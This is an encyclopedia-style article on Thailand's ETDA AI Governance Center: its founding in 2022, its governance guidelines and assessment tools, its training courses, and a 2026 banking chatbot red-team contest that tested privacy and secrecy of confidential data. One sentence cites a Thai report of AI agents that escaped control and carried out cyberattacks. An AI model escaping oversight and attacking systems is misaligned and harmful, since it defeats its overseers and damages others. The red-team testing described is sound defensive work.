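# Chaichana Mitrpant and the AI Governance Center at Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency

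## The founding of the center in 2022 and its mission

The AI Governance Center (AIGC) is a unit of the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a Thai public agency under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society. ETDA opened it on 8 November 2022 as the AI Governance Clinic. The center advises and trains organizations in AI governance, the rules, responsibilities and checks an organization or state uses to control how it builds and uses AI. It also publishes guidelines that are not legally binding. Chaichana Mitrpant, an electrical engineer with a background in cybersecurity, headed ETDA when the center opened and still headed it in June 2026.

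### ETDA and its executive director

ETDA works on electronic transactions, the dealings that people, firms and public offices complete online. It now operates under an Act published in the Government Gazette on 14 April 2019. Under Section 4, the agency's objectives are to promote and support electronic transactions and electronic commerce (English translation by ETDA, 2019). The agency took on regulatory duties at about the same time. According to The Nation's *ETDA embraces regulator role*, it was to draft the country's strategic plan for electronic transactions, regulate businesses in that field, and analyze and certify standards. It also acts as secretariat to the Electronic Transactions Committee, a statutory body. The cabinet appoints the committee's chair and eight expert members, and, according to ETDA, the agency's director serves as a member and secretary.

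The head of ETDA both promotes an industry and helps to regulate it. Chaichana said on taking the post that he wanted to balance the two, as Bangkok Post's *New ETDA head outlines core tasks for ecosystem* reported. He had joined the agency in 2011 and succeeded Surangkana Wayuparb, whose resignation had taken effect the previous December. His four-year term began on 17 July, apparently in 2020. GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies* still lists him as executive director in June 2026, well beyond a single term if 2020 is the right starting year.

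His earlier work was mostly in security. According to RSA Conference's *Dr. Chaichana Mitrpant*, a biography from his years as deputy executive director, he was in charge of digital forensics and ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team. He also supervised a policy research group and contributed to laws and regulations on secure transactions through several of the committee's subcommittees. His degrees, all in electrical engineering, are from Rice University, the University of Michigan and the University of Duisburg-Essen. GFTN's *2025 Speakers* (2025), a set of biographies for a finance conference, adds that he launched a cybersecurity training center run jointly by ASEAN and Japan. It also credits him with a "Co-Creation Regulator" model, in which the regulator works out its approach with the parties it affects. An advisory center for AI fits that model fairly well.

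### Why an electronic-transactions agency took up AI

On 26 July 2022, about three months before the launch, the cabinet approved a national AI strategy and action plan for 2022 to 2027. The plan has five strategies, according to the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), which helped present it to the cabinet. One is to prepare the country in social matters, ethics, law and regulation. The others cover infrastructure, skills, the development of AI technology, and its use in the public and private sectors. The targets for the end of 2027 include 600,000 people with some awareness of AI law and ethics, a place in the world's top 50 on the Government AI Readiness Index, and an AI law in force.

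The accounts differ on that last target. *Thailand’s AI strategy to boost economic and social wellbeing*, in which the plan's Thai drafters explain their reasoning, mentions studying how necessary AI laws are, as well as monitoring their enforcement. NECTEC's list treats the need for such laws as settled. The difference matters for the center because a government that has not yet decided whether to legislate still needs someone to tell hospitals and banks how to use AI carefully.

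The drafters also say they were spurred by Thailand's slip in 2021 on the readiness index compiled by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, where the country had done well for its region. Thailand had scored zero for "vision" because it had no formal national AI strategy. The cabinet fixed that defect by adopting one.

ETDA used the same index to argue for the center. The Story Thailand's *ETDA launches AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) with partners in healthcare sector* reports that Thailand ranked 59th of 160 countries, with an "AI governance score" of 52.63 against a world average of 47.42, but also that it fell below the average in "Governance and Ethics". These cannot be the same score. According to Rahim's (2022) summary in *Government AI Readiness 2021 Index*, the index combines 42 indicators in 10 dimensions, one of which is "Governance and Ethics". The 52.63 is therefore almost certainly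 Thailand's overall score. Read as a governance score, it would suggest that Thailand was better than most countries at governing AI, but ETDA's case for the center depended on Thailand being worse than most.

A readiness index rates what a government has in place, so a low score does not show whether AI had harmed Thai patients or bank customers. ETDA's argument was in any case about preventing harm. The agency expected well-governed AI to lower the risks of digital services, lower risks to make people trust electronic transactions, and this trust to reassure foreign investors in the long run. This reasoning explains why an agency for online transactions thought AI was part of its job, since AI was already part of the services whose safety ETDA existed to promote.

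ETDA had already begun related work before the center's launch. In its announcement of the launch, NECTEC (2022) mentions two joint studies with ETDA, one of the AI standards Thailand would need and one of how to assess AI-based software. ETDA was also running webinars with Thai and foreign experts and publishing a monthly series of e-books for the general public. Its training arm, the Academy of Digital Transformation, did much of this work.

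### The launch and the healthcare agreement

ETDA opened the clinic at an event called "Building Trust and Partnership in AI Governance", which it streamed on Facebook. Chaichana called the clinic the first of its kind in Thailand. He said its mission was to promote responsible use of AI and to provide a framework and guide for using it properly and transparently, in order to minimize risks to users. He also predicted that the country would become more competitive and its digital economy more valuable.

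On the same day, ETDA signed a memorandum of understanding with NECTEC and two public-health bodies, the Department of Medical Services and the Department of Health Service Support. The four agreed to exchange knowledge about AI and to write governance guidelines for medicine. The Story Thailand lists a national AI governance framework among the memorandum's aims, and NECTEC's announcement presents the agreement as the start of such a framework, with medicine as the first sector. Memoranda like this usually record what the parties intend and impose few obligations.

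The official reason for choosing medicine, repeated in the Government Public Relations Department's *AI Governance Clinic (AIGC)*, is that the sector was already using AI to diagnose, screen and treat patients, and ETDA wanted to head off the risks. The national plan also set aside 2022 and 2023 for healthcare, along with government services and food and agriculture. It left finance, which is much closer to ETDA's usual work, for the second phase, from 2024 to 2027.

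The health departments also gave ETDA a route to practicing doctors. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, a retina specialist at Rajavithi Hospital, which belongs to the Department of Medical Services, spoke at the launch. So did Nawanan Theera-Ampornpunt, a specialist in clinical informatics at Ramathibodi Hospital. They joined a panel on AI in medicine, its possible risks and the need for rules, with Urs Gasser, a scholar of public policy and internet governance and a dean at the Technical University of Munich (TUM).

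### The four missions

Chaichana described the clinic's purpose in general terms. Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, set out the working program and divided it into four areas, which ETDA still lists on the center's page.

The center aims to develop a governance framework for AI in electronic transactions that suits Thai conditions and agrees with international policy. These two aims can conflict, since a small Thai clinic does not have the same lawyers or engineers to implement a standard as a large European hospital group. The center's mission is to write the framework, and this gives it no power to enforce one. The guidelines that ETDA later published are part of this work.

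The center offers advice on AI policy and governance to public agencies, private organizations and interested business operators. This consultation service is the part of the program that best fits the word "clinic", because organizations bring their problems to someone who knows the subject. Its weakness is that it reaches only those who ask for advice, and the organizations most careless about AI may be the last to ask.

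The center's knowledge-sharing role is to produce and distribute information and research on using AI under proper governance. Under the launch plans, it would also train people and survey how well prepared Thai organizations were. ETDA intended the survey results to inform future legislation, standards and guidelines, so the center, though advisory, could have some influence on binding rules years before their content was settled.

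The center is to build a network of specialists from Thailand and abroad to exchange research and technical knowledge. According to the national plan, Thailand had some AI experts, but they had too little formal contact with one another.

All four missions are activities. ETDA could write the framework, answer every inquiry, publish the research and convene the experts without any hospital changing how it uses AI. Missions like these are common in the charters of advisory bodies, but they mean that counts of publications and meetings measure only the center's activity.

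The phrase "electronic transactions" seems to have restricted the center very little in practice. It limits the stated scope of the framework and the consultation, as ETDA's legal remit would suggest, but the center began with medicine, and reading a retinal scan is not a transaction in the everyday sense.

### Advisers, fellows and the question of who designed it

ETDA runs the center and draws on two outside groups. One is the International Policy Advisory Panel (IPAP), which Gasser chairs. Its task is to advise the center on governance, publications, training and international contacts. ETDA's list of panel members dates from 2024 or later and may not match the 2022 panel. It has nine members, seven of them at institutions abroad. Those seven include Kerstin Vokinger, who holds a chair in law and medicine at the University of Zurich; Stefaan Verhulst, who co-founded the GovLab, a governance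 research group at New York University; Albert Bifet, a professor of AI at the University of Waikato in New Zealand; and Sandra Cortesi, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The two Thai members are Nawanan, from the launch panel, and Rom Hiranpruk, who sits on the supervisory board of the national cybersecurity agency.

The panel is strong on law, policy and the study of the internet. The center relies on its expert fellows for knowledge of Thai courts, companies and hospitals. They carry out policy and technical research, develop courses and provide the consultation service. ETDA names 21 fellows, including Sak. The lawyers include Bhumindr Butr-Indr of Thammasat University and Eakacet Vinijkul of the Administrative Court Office. Saliltorn Thongmeensuk studies digital law at the Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank. Piyalitt Ittichaiwong researches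 medical AI at Siriraj Hospital, Sarawoot Kongyoung works at NECTEC, and Komes Chandavimol works for KBTG, the technology group of Kasikornbank.

Some fellows also have a commercial stake in the field. Piyalitt co-founded an AI company, as did the computer engineer Theerawit Wilaiprasitporn, and Sathapon Patanakuha is chief executive of Guardian AI Lab. It would be hard to staff such a group otherwise in a country with few AI specialists, and people who build these systems know things that law professors do not. Still, a client seeking advice on governing AI has reason to ask about the adviser's commercial interests.

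Sources differ on who designed the clinic. Reports from November 2022 present it as ETDA's creation, with unnamed partners at home and overseas. TUM's *Insights from Building an AI Governance Clinic in Thailand* describes it as co-designed with ETDA and Digital Asia Hub Thailand, a digital-policy research group, and says that Gasser and Constanze Albrecht wrote about what they had learned while "incubating" it. Another TUM notice, about a course for hospital leaders, names Digital Asia Hub Thailand as the incubator. These accounts are compatible if the academics and the research group worked out the model while ETDA supplied the mandate, the staff and the Thai partners, which seems the most likely explanation. The sources show that Chaichana, as head of ETDA, took on the project and argued for it in public. Sak set out the program, gave the opening lecture and moderated the panel.

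In their short essay, Gasser and Albrecht also give a reason for the center that differs from ETDA's. According to TUM's summary, governments and other bodies had already produced many AI principles and frameworks, and the European Union's AI Act was about to join them. They argue that abstract principles are hard to put into practice, especially where money and staff are short. On this view, Thailand in 2022 mainly needed help applying existing principles, and another framework would do little by itself. ETDA listed the framework first. If Gasser and Albrecht are right, consultation and training deserved at least as much of the center's effort. Because they helped build the clinic, their essay is better evidence of what they were trying to do than of whether it worked.

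### From Clinic to Center

The unit's English name changed from "Clinic" to "Center" between its launch and 25 June 2024, when The Reporter Asia's *AIGC by ETDA Delighted with the Success of AiX Program’s Second Edition* (2024) used "AI Governance Center". The two names seem to have overlapped. TUM's notice of the essay, from when the EU's Act was nearing adoption, still uses "Clinic", and OpenGov Asia's *Thailand transforming governance with AI* uses both in "AI Governance Clinic by ETDA (AIGC Centre)". The Thai name may account for some of the confusion, because it begins with *sun*, the ordinary word for a center, and the abbreviation AIGC fits both English names.

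By July 2025, "Center" was the official English form. It appears in the title of *AI Governance Center* (2025), an entry that Thailand's national contact point submitted to the OECD's register of AI policies. The entry traces the unit's founding to the national plan. *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026* announced that the unit would become the AI Governance Practice Center.

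## Guidelines, assessment tools and testing

The first of the center's four missions was to write a governance framework. The center has so far produced two guidelines, one for executives in 2023 and one on generative AI in 2024. ETDA offers self-assessment tools to help managers apply them. By July 2026 there was also a Thai procedure for judging how an AI system affects people, and ETDA had helped run a contest to find weaknesses in a simulated bank's chatbot.

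### The guideline for executives

Thailand's cabinet approved the Thailand AI Ethics Guideline in 2021, before the center existed. Its implementation "remains limited", according to *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies that names ETDA as the responsible body. The 2023 guideline of the same name was meant to be more practical and easier for heads of organizations to understand.

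ETDA's *Thailand’s AI Governance Guideline for Executive*, a set of English slides, keeps the six principles of the ethics guideline: competitiveness and sustainable development; laws, ethics and international standards; transparency and accountability; security and privacy; fairness; and reliability. The first is an economic aim, which is unusual in a code of ethics but natural for an agency that also promotes digital business. The slides do not rank the principles, so a manager who finds that the most reliable system is also the hardest to explain has to decide which principle to put first.

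ETDA sorts the decisions managers must make into three pillars. For the governance structure pillar, managers set up a council to oversee AI or give the job to an existing body, such as an ethics board. The council needs a senior executive who can set direction and provide resources, and people from the legal or compliance, business and technical teams. Regulators or outside experts can join if necessary. The council sets policy, monitors whether the AI performs as intended and stays within the law, and evaluates whether the arrangement works. Managers also decide who approves strategy, who builds and tests the systems, and what each group needs to learn.

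Under AI strategy, managers identify where AI could add value, rank the possible uses by importance and readiness, plan the data they need, and draw up a roadmap with a prototype. They also assess risks, and ETDA lists examples such as cyberattacks, privacy breaches, unfair treatment, poor data and reputational damage. For assessment methods, ETDA refers them to frameworks from the standards body ISO and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

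Part of managing risk is deciding how much control people keep, and ETDA distinguishes three levels:

- Human in the loop: the AI only informs or recommends, and people make every decision. ETDA's example is AI that helps a doctor diagnose disease.
- Human over the loop: the AI acts by itself, but people can step in or stop it, as with a camera system that inspects products.
- Human out of the loop: the AI acts by itself and people cannot intervene. ETDA's examples are chatbots and product recommendations.

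The choice depends on how high the risk is, how severe the harm could be, whether it could be remedied, and whether a person could realistically intervene. By these criteria, chatbots are a poor example of a system to leave unsupervised. In 2024 the center published a case in which a chatbot gave out confidential staff records, and in 2026 it chose a bank chatbot as the target of its first red-teaming event.

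The third pillar, AI operation, covers a system from design and data preparation through deployment and monitoring to retirement. Managers decide what to tell users, including when they are dealing with AI and what its limits are. They also set up a channel for complaints and, where possible, explain how to turn the AI functions off.

Throughout the slides, ETDA measures risk against the organization's "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to accept. The assessment is supposed to include harm to individuals and society, but the organization still sets the limit. This works well enough when the organization would bear the loss, but less well when the loss would fall on a patient or borrower who had no part in setting the limit.

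Sources differ on whether the guideline is binding. Bangkok Post reported, apparently in late 2024, that all government agencies would have to follow the national AI guidelines from 2025. But the OECD register, in an entry last updated in December 2025, classed the executive guideline as non-binding, and ETDA was still proposing binding rules for state agencies in 2026.

### The generative AI guideline

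Organizations had been asking the center whether using tools such as ChatGPT was legal and ethical. The digital ministry and ETDA issued a second guideline through the center on 30 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations*.

AIGC's *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* (2024) is for executives and staff in the public and private sectors. It covers AI that responds to prompts by creating new content, such as text, images, video or code. The center contrasts this with traditional AI, which makes predictions, decisions or recommendations. Its example of traditional AI is software that diagnoses lung disease from X-rays. Organizations are not legally required to follow the guideline, in whole or in part.

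The center took its list of 12 risks from NIST. The system may produce plausible but false answers, which NIST calls confabulation, and people may use it to spread false or distorted information. It may also produce dangerous or violent recommendations, obscene or abusive material, or toxic or biased material, or help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three more risks concern privacy, information security and intellectual property. The last three are people trusting the system too much or too little, environmental harm from training models, and unchecked components from outside suppliers.

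Borrowing the list keeps Thai guidance in line with international practice, but some of the risks will mean little to a personnel department. The center therefore advises each organization to weigh the likelihood and impact of each risk for its own uses. It then recommends nine kinds of control:

- set rules for using generative AI and say who answers for the results;
- review compliance with laws and regulations regularly;
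- train staff in ethical use and check that they follow good practice;
- keep people involved in the work, so that nobody relies on the AI too heavily;
- have different departments assess and manage risks together;
- govern the data that staff put into the system;
- evaluate the system before and after launch, and act on users' feedback;
- assess products and services from outside suppliers;
- protect systems and data against unauthorized access.

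Two worked cases show how to match controls to risks. In one, a personnel department's chatbot invents staff benefits and gives one employee another's personal data. The center suggests adding a button for reporting bad answers, making the chatbot draw on the organization's own documents, and tightening control over which data it can reach. The button is of limited use because an employee who receives a convincing false answer has no reason to press it. The data restrictions are more reliable because they work whether or not anyone notices a problem.

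In the other case, a bank uses generative AI to write credit-card advertisements. The text may misstate the card's benefits, leave out conditions or resemble someone else's copyrighted advertisement. The main control is that marketing staff check each text and decide whether to accept it before it reaches a customer.

The center also describes three ways to adopt the technology. An "adopter" uses a finished product, a "customizer" adapts an existing model with its own data, and a "maker" trains a new model from scratch. Adopters have the easiest start but the least influence over how the model works, so assessing suppliers probably matters more for them than most other controls.

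The guideline is also dated, because its sensible rule of checking a text before using it is much harder to apply to AI agents than to systems that only write. Agents carry out tasks by themselves and may have acted before anyone reads their output. Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (November 2026), a Thai overview of AI governance, argues that agents have made governance more urgent, and cites the OpenAI agents that escaped control and carried out cyberattacks.

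### Tools for readiness, risk and ethical impact

Three toolkits accompany the executive guideline: a readiness assessment, a "use case canvas" and a risk assessment. Judging by its name, the canvas is a form for describing one proposed use of AI. The other two are slightly better documented.

The AI Readiness Scan is a self-assessment that shows organizations how well prepared they are to use AI. *AI Governance Center*, the OECD entry from July 2025, names the scan but does not give its questions or scoring. The best evidence of its contents is a national readiness survey that ETDA ran in 2024. ETDA's *AI Readiness Measurement* (2024) divides readiness into strategy and organizational capability, infrastructure and data, personnel, technology, and governance, and the scan probably covers similar areas. By November 2026, ETDA had developed the scan for organizations to use, according to Post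 Today.

ETDA has also developed the risk assessment tool. If the tool follows the guidelines, a manager enters a planned use of AI, estimates the likelihood and impact of each risk, and gets a list of risks to reduce and a suitable level of human control. A hospital would then use the scan to check whether it is ready for AI in general, and the risk tool to decide whether a particular product is a good idea.

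A sandbox is a controlled setting where developers can try out a system before the public depends on it. In July 2025 the OECD entry said that the center's AI Sandbox focused on testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and might expand to other kinds of AI. In November 2026, however, Post Today still listed a "Governance Sandbox" among ETDA's plans. The simplest explanation is that ETDA has tried a narrow version and now plans a broader one, but these could be two separate projects.

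The Thai AI EIA Playbook adapts the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), a UNESCO procedure for identifying, before and during an AI system's use, who it may affect and how. ThaiPR.NET's *ถอดบทเรียน “AIGW 2026”* (2026), a press release about AI Governance Week 2026, lists the six steps an organization works through for a proposed system: define the goal, identify those affected, assess the risks, set safeguards before use, assign responsibility, and monitor the system in use. The result should be a set of safeguards with a named person responsible for them. The Playbook existed in some form by July 2026, but it is unclear whether ETDA had published it for general use.

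An organization identifies the people affected before it assesses the risks, so it has to consider what could go wrong for them as well as for itself. This partly makes up for the executive guideline's reliance on risk appetite.

### An illustration: eye screening at a public hospital

The following invented case shows how the tools could fit together. A public hospital is considering software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Such technology exists, and Google (2024) named AI-assisted screening for the disease as one way Thailand could benefit from AI, in a post about a conference that ETDA organized.

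The hospital begins with the readiness scan, assumed here to cover the five areas of ETDA's survey. The hospital has a clear purpose, good cameras, a records system that can store the images, and nurses who can take the photographs. Governance is the weak point, because nobody is responsible for investigating the software's mistakes. The hospital decides to fix this before it buys anything.

It then turns to the three pillars. For governance structure, the hospital's ethics board takes on the role of the AI council and adds an eye specialist, an IT manager and a lawyer. For strategy, the board chooses to start in one diabetes clinic and must decide how much human control to require. ETDA's slides put AI that helps doctors diagnose disease, as this system does, in the human-in-the-loop category. But if the clinic sends patients home whenever the software finds no disease, the software has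 made the decision. Vision loss may be irreversible, so the board requires a trained person to review every image before the patient gets a result. This reduces the time the software saves, and the board may want to relax the rule later if the evidence supports it. For operation, the hospital plans how to test the software, inform patients, collect complaints and eventually retire the system.

The six EIA steps make the plan more specific:

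1. Define the goal. The hospital wants to find treatable disease earlier, and will judge the software by that and not by the number of images it processes.
2. Identify those affected. They include patients, nurses, the eye specialists who receive referrals, and people whose eyes are hard to photograph, for example because of cataracts.
3. Assess the risks. The software could miss disease, send too many healthy people to specialists or perform worse for some groups of patients. Someone could also leak the images.
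4. Set safeguards. Before launch, the hospital tests the software on images from its own patients, restricts access to the data and sends every unreadable image to a specialist.
5. Assign responsibility. One doctor answers for the screening results and has the power to suspend the software. A manager deals with the supplier.
6. Monitor use. The hospital tracks missed cases, unnecessary referrals and complaints, and repeats its tests whenever the supplier updates the software.

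The generative AI guideline is barely relevant, since the software classifies images and doesn't create content. It would apply if the hospital added a chatbot to explain the results to patients.

### The banking red-team challenge

The hospital would be testing its own purchase, whereas ETDA invited outsiders to look for faults at the Thailand Banking AI Red Team Challenge 2026, held in Bangkok on 3 July, the last day of AI Governance Week. Red teaming means testing an AI system for weaknesses so that its owner can fix them before they cause harm. Thairath Online's *ETDA Concludes AI Governance Week 2026* (2026) calls the challenge the country's first simulated test of AI systems in a banking setting.

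ETDA organized it through the center, with NECTEC, the banking sector's computer emergency response team (TB-CERT) and the National Cyber Security Agency. They started with banks because banks hold sensitive personal data, matter to the whole economy and depend on trust. Thai banks are also using more language models, in customer service and internal work.

The contest covered five dimensions:

- safety: whether the AI behaves in unsafe ways;
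- security: whether its technical protections hold;
- privacy: whether it discloses data without authorization;
- fairness: whether it produces unfair results;
- reliability: whether its answers are accurate and consistent.

Contestants worked on two tracks. In the first, they talked to a simulated bank's chatbot as ordinary customers might and looked for unethical behavior. The second, more technical track tested whether the system could keep confidential information secret.

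The day ended with awards for the teams that best identified risks and weaknesses. Thairath Online's report doesn't include the winners, their scores or the number of faults found. Even full results would be weak evidence about the safety of any real Thai bank, because the chatbot was a simulation. The event does show that ETDA could bring the banking and cybersecurity bodies together to test a system.

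The challenge's lasting value depends on what happens to its data. NECTEC runs AI Thailand Benchmark, a platform for evaluating the performance and safety of AI that handles speech, images or text. In the ThaiPR.NET press release *ETDA จับมือ เนคเทค TB-CERT สกมช.* (2026), NECTEC's deputy director Sawit Kasuriya explains that the platform uses blind tests, with data that developers have never seen. NECTEC plans to turn the results of the challenge into a safety test for language models on a national leaderboard. The contestants have already seen part of that material, so NECTEC would need to add new cases to keep the test blind. Thairath Online reports that the results should also inform risk-assessment guidelines and testing standards, first for finance and then for other industries.

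### Where self-assessment can fail

Voluntary self-assessment can fail simply because organizations do not do it. The clearest Thai evidence is the slow uptake of the 2021 ethics guideline, reported in the official entry for ETDA's own guideline. ETDA responded with clearer guidance and training, which help managers who did not understand the principles more than those who understood them but had other priorities. Post Today reports that over 88% of organizations worldwide use AI and that only 8% of these have full AI governance. The origin of these figures is unclear, and they do not measure the center's work, but they suggest that the problem is not unique to Thailand.

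An organization can also fill in every form honestly and still misjudge its risks. At the banking event, Chaichana warned of "blind spots", weaknesses that go unnoticed during design, development or early testing and cause harm once the system is in use. A self-assessment can record only what the organization already knows. In the invented case, a hospital that had never tried the software on its own patients could truthfully report that it knew of no errors. A department that rates the risks of a system it wants to buy also has a conflict of interest, which a mixed council of the kind ETDA recommends only partly removes.

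Chaichana's answer to the criticism is more testing. Thairath Online reported him as saying that governance could not stop at policies and guidelines, and that it needed ways to test whether systems were safe, trustworthy and fair. In effect, he accepts much of the criticism. Blind tests by NECTEC would give a buyer evidence that does not come from the seller or the buyer's own staff. So far, though, the plans for using the challenge data concern language models, and the hospital's retinal software would need a different test.

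Testing also does not determine what happens to an organization that finds a problem and carries on. Sak Segkhoonthod, the ETDA adviser who set out the center's program, told Bangkok Post that existing laws on personal data, intellectual property and computer crime already support liability in cases such as privacy violations. He defended the lack of an AI law, saying that the technology was changing quickly and too much regulation could disrupt the industry. However, the existing laws mostly help after the damage is done, and they do not require a hospital to complete a readiness scan or show anyone the result. In an article on the digital newsstand Magzter, Sak acknowledged that enforcement had so far rested on "soft laws or guidelines" and said that Thailand needed an AI law.

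## Training, advice and partnerships

As long as its guidelines are voluntary, the center has to persuade organizations to use them, which it does through courses, advice and partnerships. According to *AI Governance Center*, the OECD entry from July 2025, the center's training and knowledge sharing reached more than 20,000 participants in 2024. That total is hard to interpret because it combines executives who spent weeks on a course with people who may have heard a single talk.

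### Courses for executives, staff and trainers

The AI Executive Program (AiX) is the longest course. Its second edition, on healthcare, ran from 19 April to 14 June 2024. ETDA aimed it at executives, doctors, researchers, investors and start-ups. The 41-hour program began with the basics of AI and went on to ethics, health data, risk management and clinical uses. Participants tried out a risk-assessment toolkit and visited Singapore for three days to study its policies. The visit took up 15 hours, more than the units on ethics and risk management combined. Participants presented projects at the end of the program.

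Leaders from more than 17 healthcare organizations, including hospitals, insurers and medical technology firms, took part in the course, according to The Reporter Asia. Chaichana said that AI could greatly improve health services but could also harm patients if organizations introduced it badly. Executives are a sensible audience for that warning because they approve purchases and can assign responsibility for a system. However, ETDA listed frequent transfers of managers among the obstacles to AI work in Thai healthcare in its 2024 readiness study, so a hospital may lose the benefit of the course when its trained executive leaves.

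The AI Change Agent Program (AICA) is shorter and open to a wider group: operational staff, junior and middle managers, business owners and interested members of the public. They need no knowledge of AI. ETDA's *AI Change Agent Program* describes the two courses offered in the fifth round, in February 2026, each lasting two days. On the strategy course, participants look for possible uses of AI, rank them by impact and feasibility, score their organization's readiness and draw up a roadmap. They also learn how to choose a supplier and redesign jobs around AI. The governance course covers ethics, company policies and the EU's AI Act, with exercises in assessing impact and risk. Participants take the toolkits home, so the program also distributes the center's tools.

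ETDA presents the program as preparation for the role of chief AI officer. Four days is very little time for that, especially for people who start with no knowledge of AI. A more realistic result is that employees can complete a risk assessment and know when to ask a lawyer.

Each course had 50 places and cost 25,000 baht, or 45,000 baht for both. Participants could apply for a 200% tax deduction, but the courses are still easier for banks and large hospitals to afford than for small firms, which ETDA singled out in a study as needing help with the cost of AI. If earlier rounds were about the same size, courses like these account for only a small part of the 20,000 participants in 2024. Most of the others probably attended talks or watched online.

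Train the Trainer is a way around this limit because its students go on to teach others. The center has run a version for in-house trainers at SCG, an industrial group best known for cement and building materials. According to GovInsider, the wider program is meant to grow from 40 trainers to reach 3,000 executives by 2027, which is 75 executives for each original trainer. ETDA does not appear to have published a syllabus or a count of the executives reached so far. The quality of the teaching will also depend on people outside the center. A company trainer knows the business better than an ETDA lecturer, but may struggle with a legal question that the course did not cover.

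The center also teaches people abroad. With the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, it has organized a free 90-minute online class on Thailand's experience, which ITU lists as introductory. ETDA's digital-citizen training is a separate program for the general public, so the people who complete it should not be counted as trained in AI governance. Thailand4's *ETDA Launches 'Awakening Digital Literacy Creator 2026' to Elevate Thailand's Digital Immunity* (2026) reports that more than 21,443 people completed that program in the first five months of 2026.

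### What a consultation involves

No detailed account of a consultation is public. On the center's page, ETDA gives only headlines about its work with particular clients and audiences:

- Thai Life Insurance: advice, and training to help staff understand AI governance.
- SCG: the course for in-house trainers.
- Banks: work by the center's experts to raise awareness of AI governance in the sector.
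- Chulalongkorn University's medical faculty: an activity to promote well-governed AI in health, titled "Shaping the Future: AI Integration in MDCU".

Only the Thai Life headline mentions consultation. The other three describe teaching or raising awareness, so the center's advisory mission seems to overlap heavily with its training.

An insurer might ask, for instance, whether software may reject a claim before any employee has read it. A good adviser would ask what data the software uses, how often it is wrong and how a customer can appeal, and would later check whether the company had followed the advice. ETDA has disclosed no such details about Thai Life, nor how many clients the center has advised.

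Confidentiality probably explains some of the silence, because companies do not like to publicize their weaknesses, but the center could still publish cases without names. It may also have more to report in future. Pattaya Mail's *Thailand expands AI governance efforts with week-long national forum* (2026) describes plans for the expanded center to advise clients from the first readiness assessment to monitoring after deployment, which would let it see whether they had changed anything.

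### AI in schools

The center's work with schools is better documented. It began after a student used generative AI to alter a classmate's image and circulated the result. Chaichana described the case at AI Governance Week 2026 without naming the school.

ETDA responded with a pilot program that trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics and gave them a simplified version of its generative AI guidelines, to help them use AI responsibly in teaching. ETDA then developed an AI playbook for schools, adapted from UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. Teachers, parents and students worked together to identify what could go wrong when a school adopts AI.

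These measures only partly address the incident, because a student can alter photographs on a phone at home even if the school assesses its own software carefully. Teachers also need to know how to get the images taken down, support the victim and deal with the student responsible. GovInsider's account does not make clear whether the training or the playbook covers any of this.

The pilot is also small relative to the problem. More than 90% of Thai students and 81% of teachers use generative AI, according to research reported in The Nation's *Thailand Leads ASEAN in AI Adoption* (2026), while teachers and institutions lack the training to manage it.

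In July 2026, ETDA expanded its focus from single schools to the education system, holding a focus group with UNICEF Thailand, experts from Silpakorn University, the Office of the Basic Education Commission (which runs most state schools) and the Institute for the Promotion of Teaching Science and Technology. Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that more than 100 people came, including school heads, teachers, parents, academics and representatives of companies and civil society groups. They discussed problems with AI in school administration, teaching and student assessment.

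Chaichana told them that AI could support personalized learning and make teaching more effective. He also said that schools had to protect personal data, reduce bias, give students equal access and safeguard children's rights, especially those of vulnerable children. ETDA plans to use the discussion to write a governance framework for schools, teachers and technology developers. Bangkokbiznews does not list students among the participants. If none took part, ETDA should consult students before it finishes the framework, since they know how their classmates use these tools.

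### What the partners contribute

Universities give the center experts and places to test its guidance. OpenGov Asia (2023) reported that the center signed an agreement with Mahidol University in 2023 to pilot the executive guideline. The center was also preparing to bring together more than 33 partners from health, finance and government to discuss how to apply the guideline. These organizations could show ETDA practical problems with its advice that academics and officials might miss. Neither ETDA nor Mahidol seems to have published the results of the pilot.

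The center's relationship with Mahidol University has lasted. Four of the center's 21 expert fellows hold posts there, and in December 2025 about 60 university staff attended a joint seminar on putting AI governance into practice, according to ICT Mahidol, the university's technology faculty.

The center's agreement with South Korea's AI Industry Cluster Agency (AICA, unrelated to the Change Agent Program with the same initials) is meant to build a network between the two countries. ETDA announced the agreement along with its participation in a 2024 conference in Gwangju. ETDA has published little else about the agreement, so it is stronger evidence that the two organizations have been in contact than that they have worked together.

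Technology companies contribute teachers, products and practical knowledge. At AI Governance Week 2026, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Meta ran workshops where participants practiced checking AI's answers, protecting data and keeping humans in control. ETDA could hardly run these workshops as well alone, because the companies know their own products best.

ETDA brought together 77 speakers from 53 organizations for the event, which ran from 29 June to 3 July. The 51 sessions drew more than 1,000 people in person and 24,000 online viewers, according to ThaiPR.NET's press release looking back on the week. The speakers' organizations had not necessarily adopted the center's guidance.

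One of those institutions was IRCAI, an AI research center in Slovenia under UNESCO's auspices. IRCAI (2026) praised Thailand's work as practical and mentioned the two governance guidelines and others on redesigning jobs for AI. IRCAI spoke on one of ETDA's panels and wants to work with the agency again, so its praise is not an independent evaluation.

### Companies and conflicts of interest

In May 2024, Google launched its own policy agenda for AI in Thailand at an ETDA conference. In July 2025, it ran the AI Policy and Skilling Lab, a program for policymakers, executives and practitioners, with ETDA and Chulalongkorn University. Google's vice president for government affairs in emerging markets gave a keynote on AI as "a Liberator of Human Potential", according to Chulalongkorn University's *AI for Creativity* (2025).

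The software company SAP worked with ETDA and the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI) on a white paper in which they forecast that the Thai AI market would grow from 48 billion baht in 2024 to 130 billion in 2030 (Leea-Nguansuk, 2025, *Data quality concerns a barrier to adoption of AI*).

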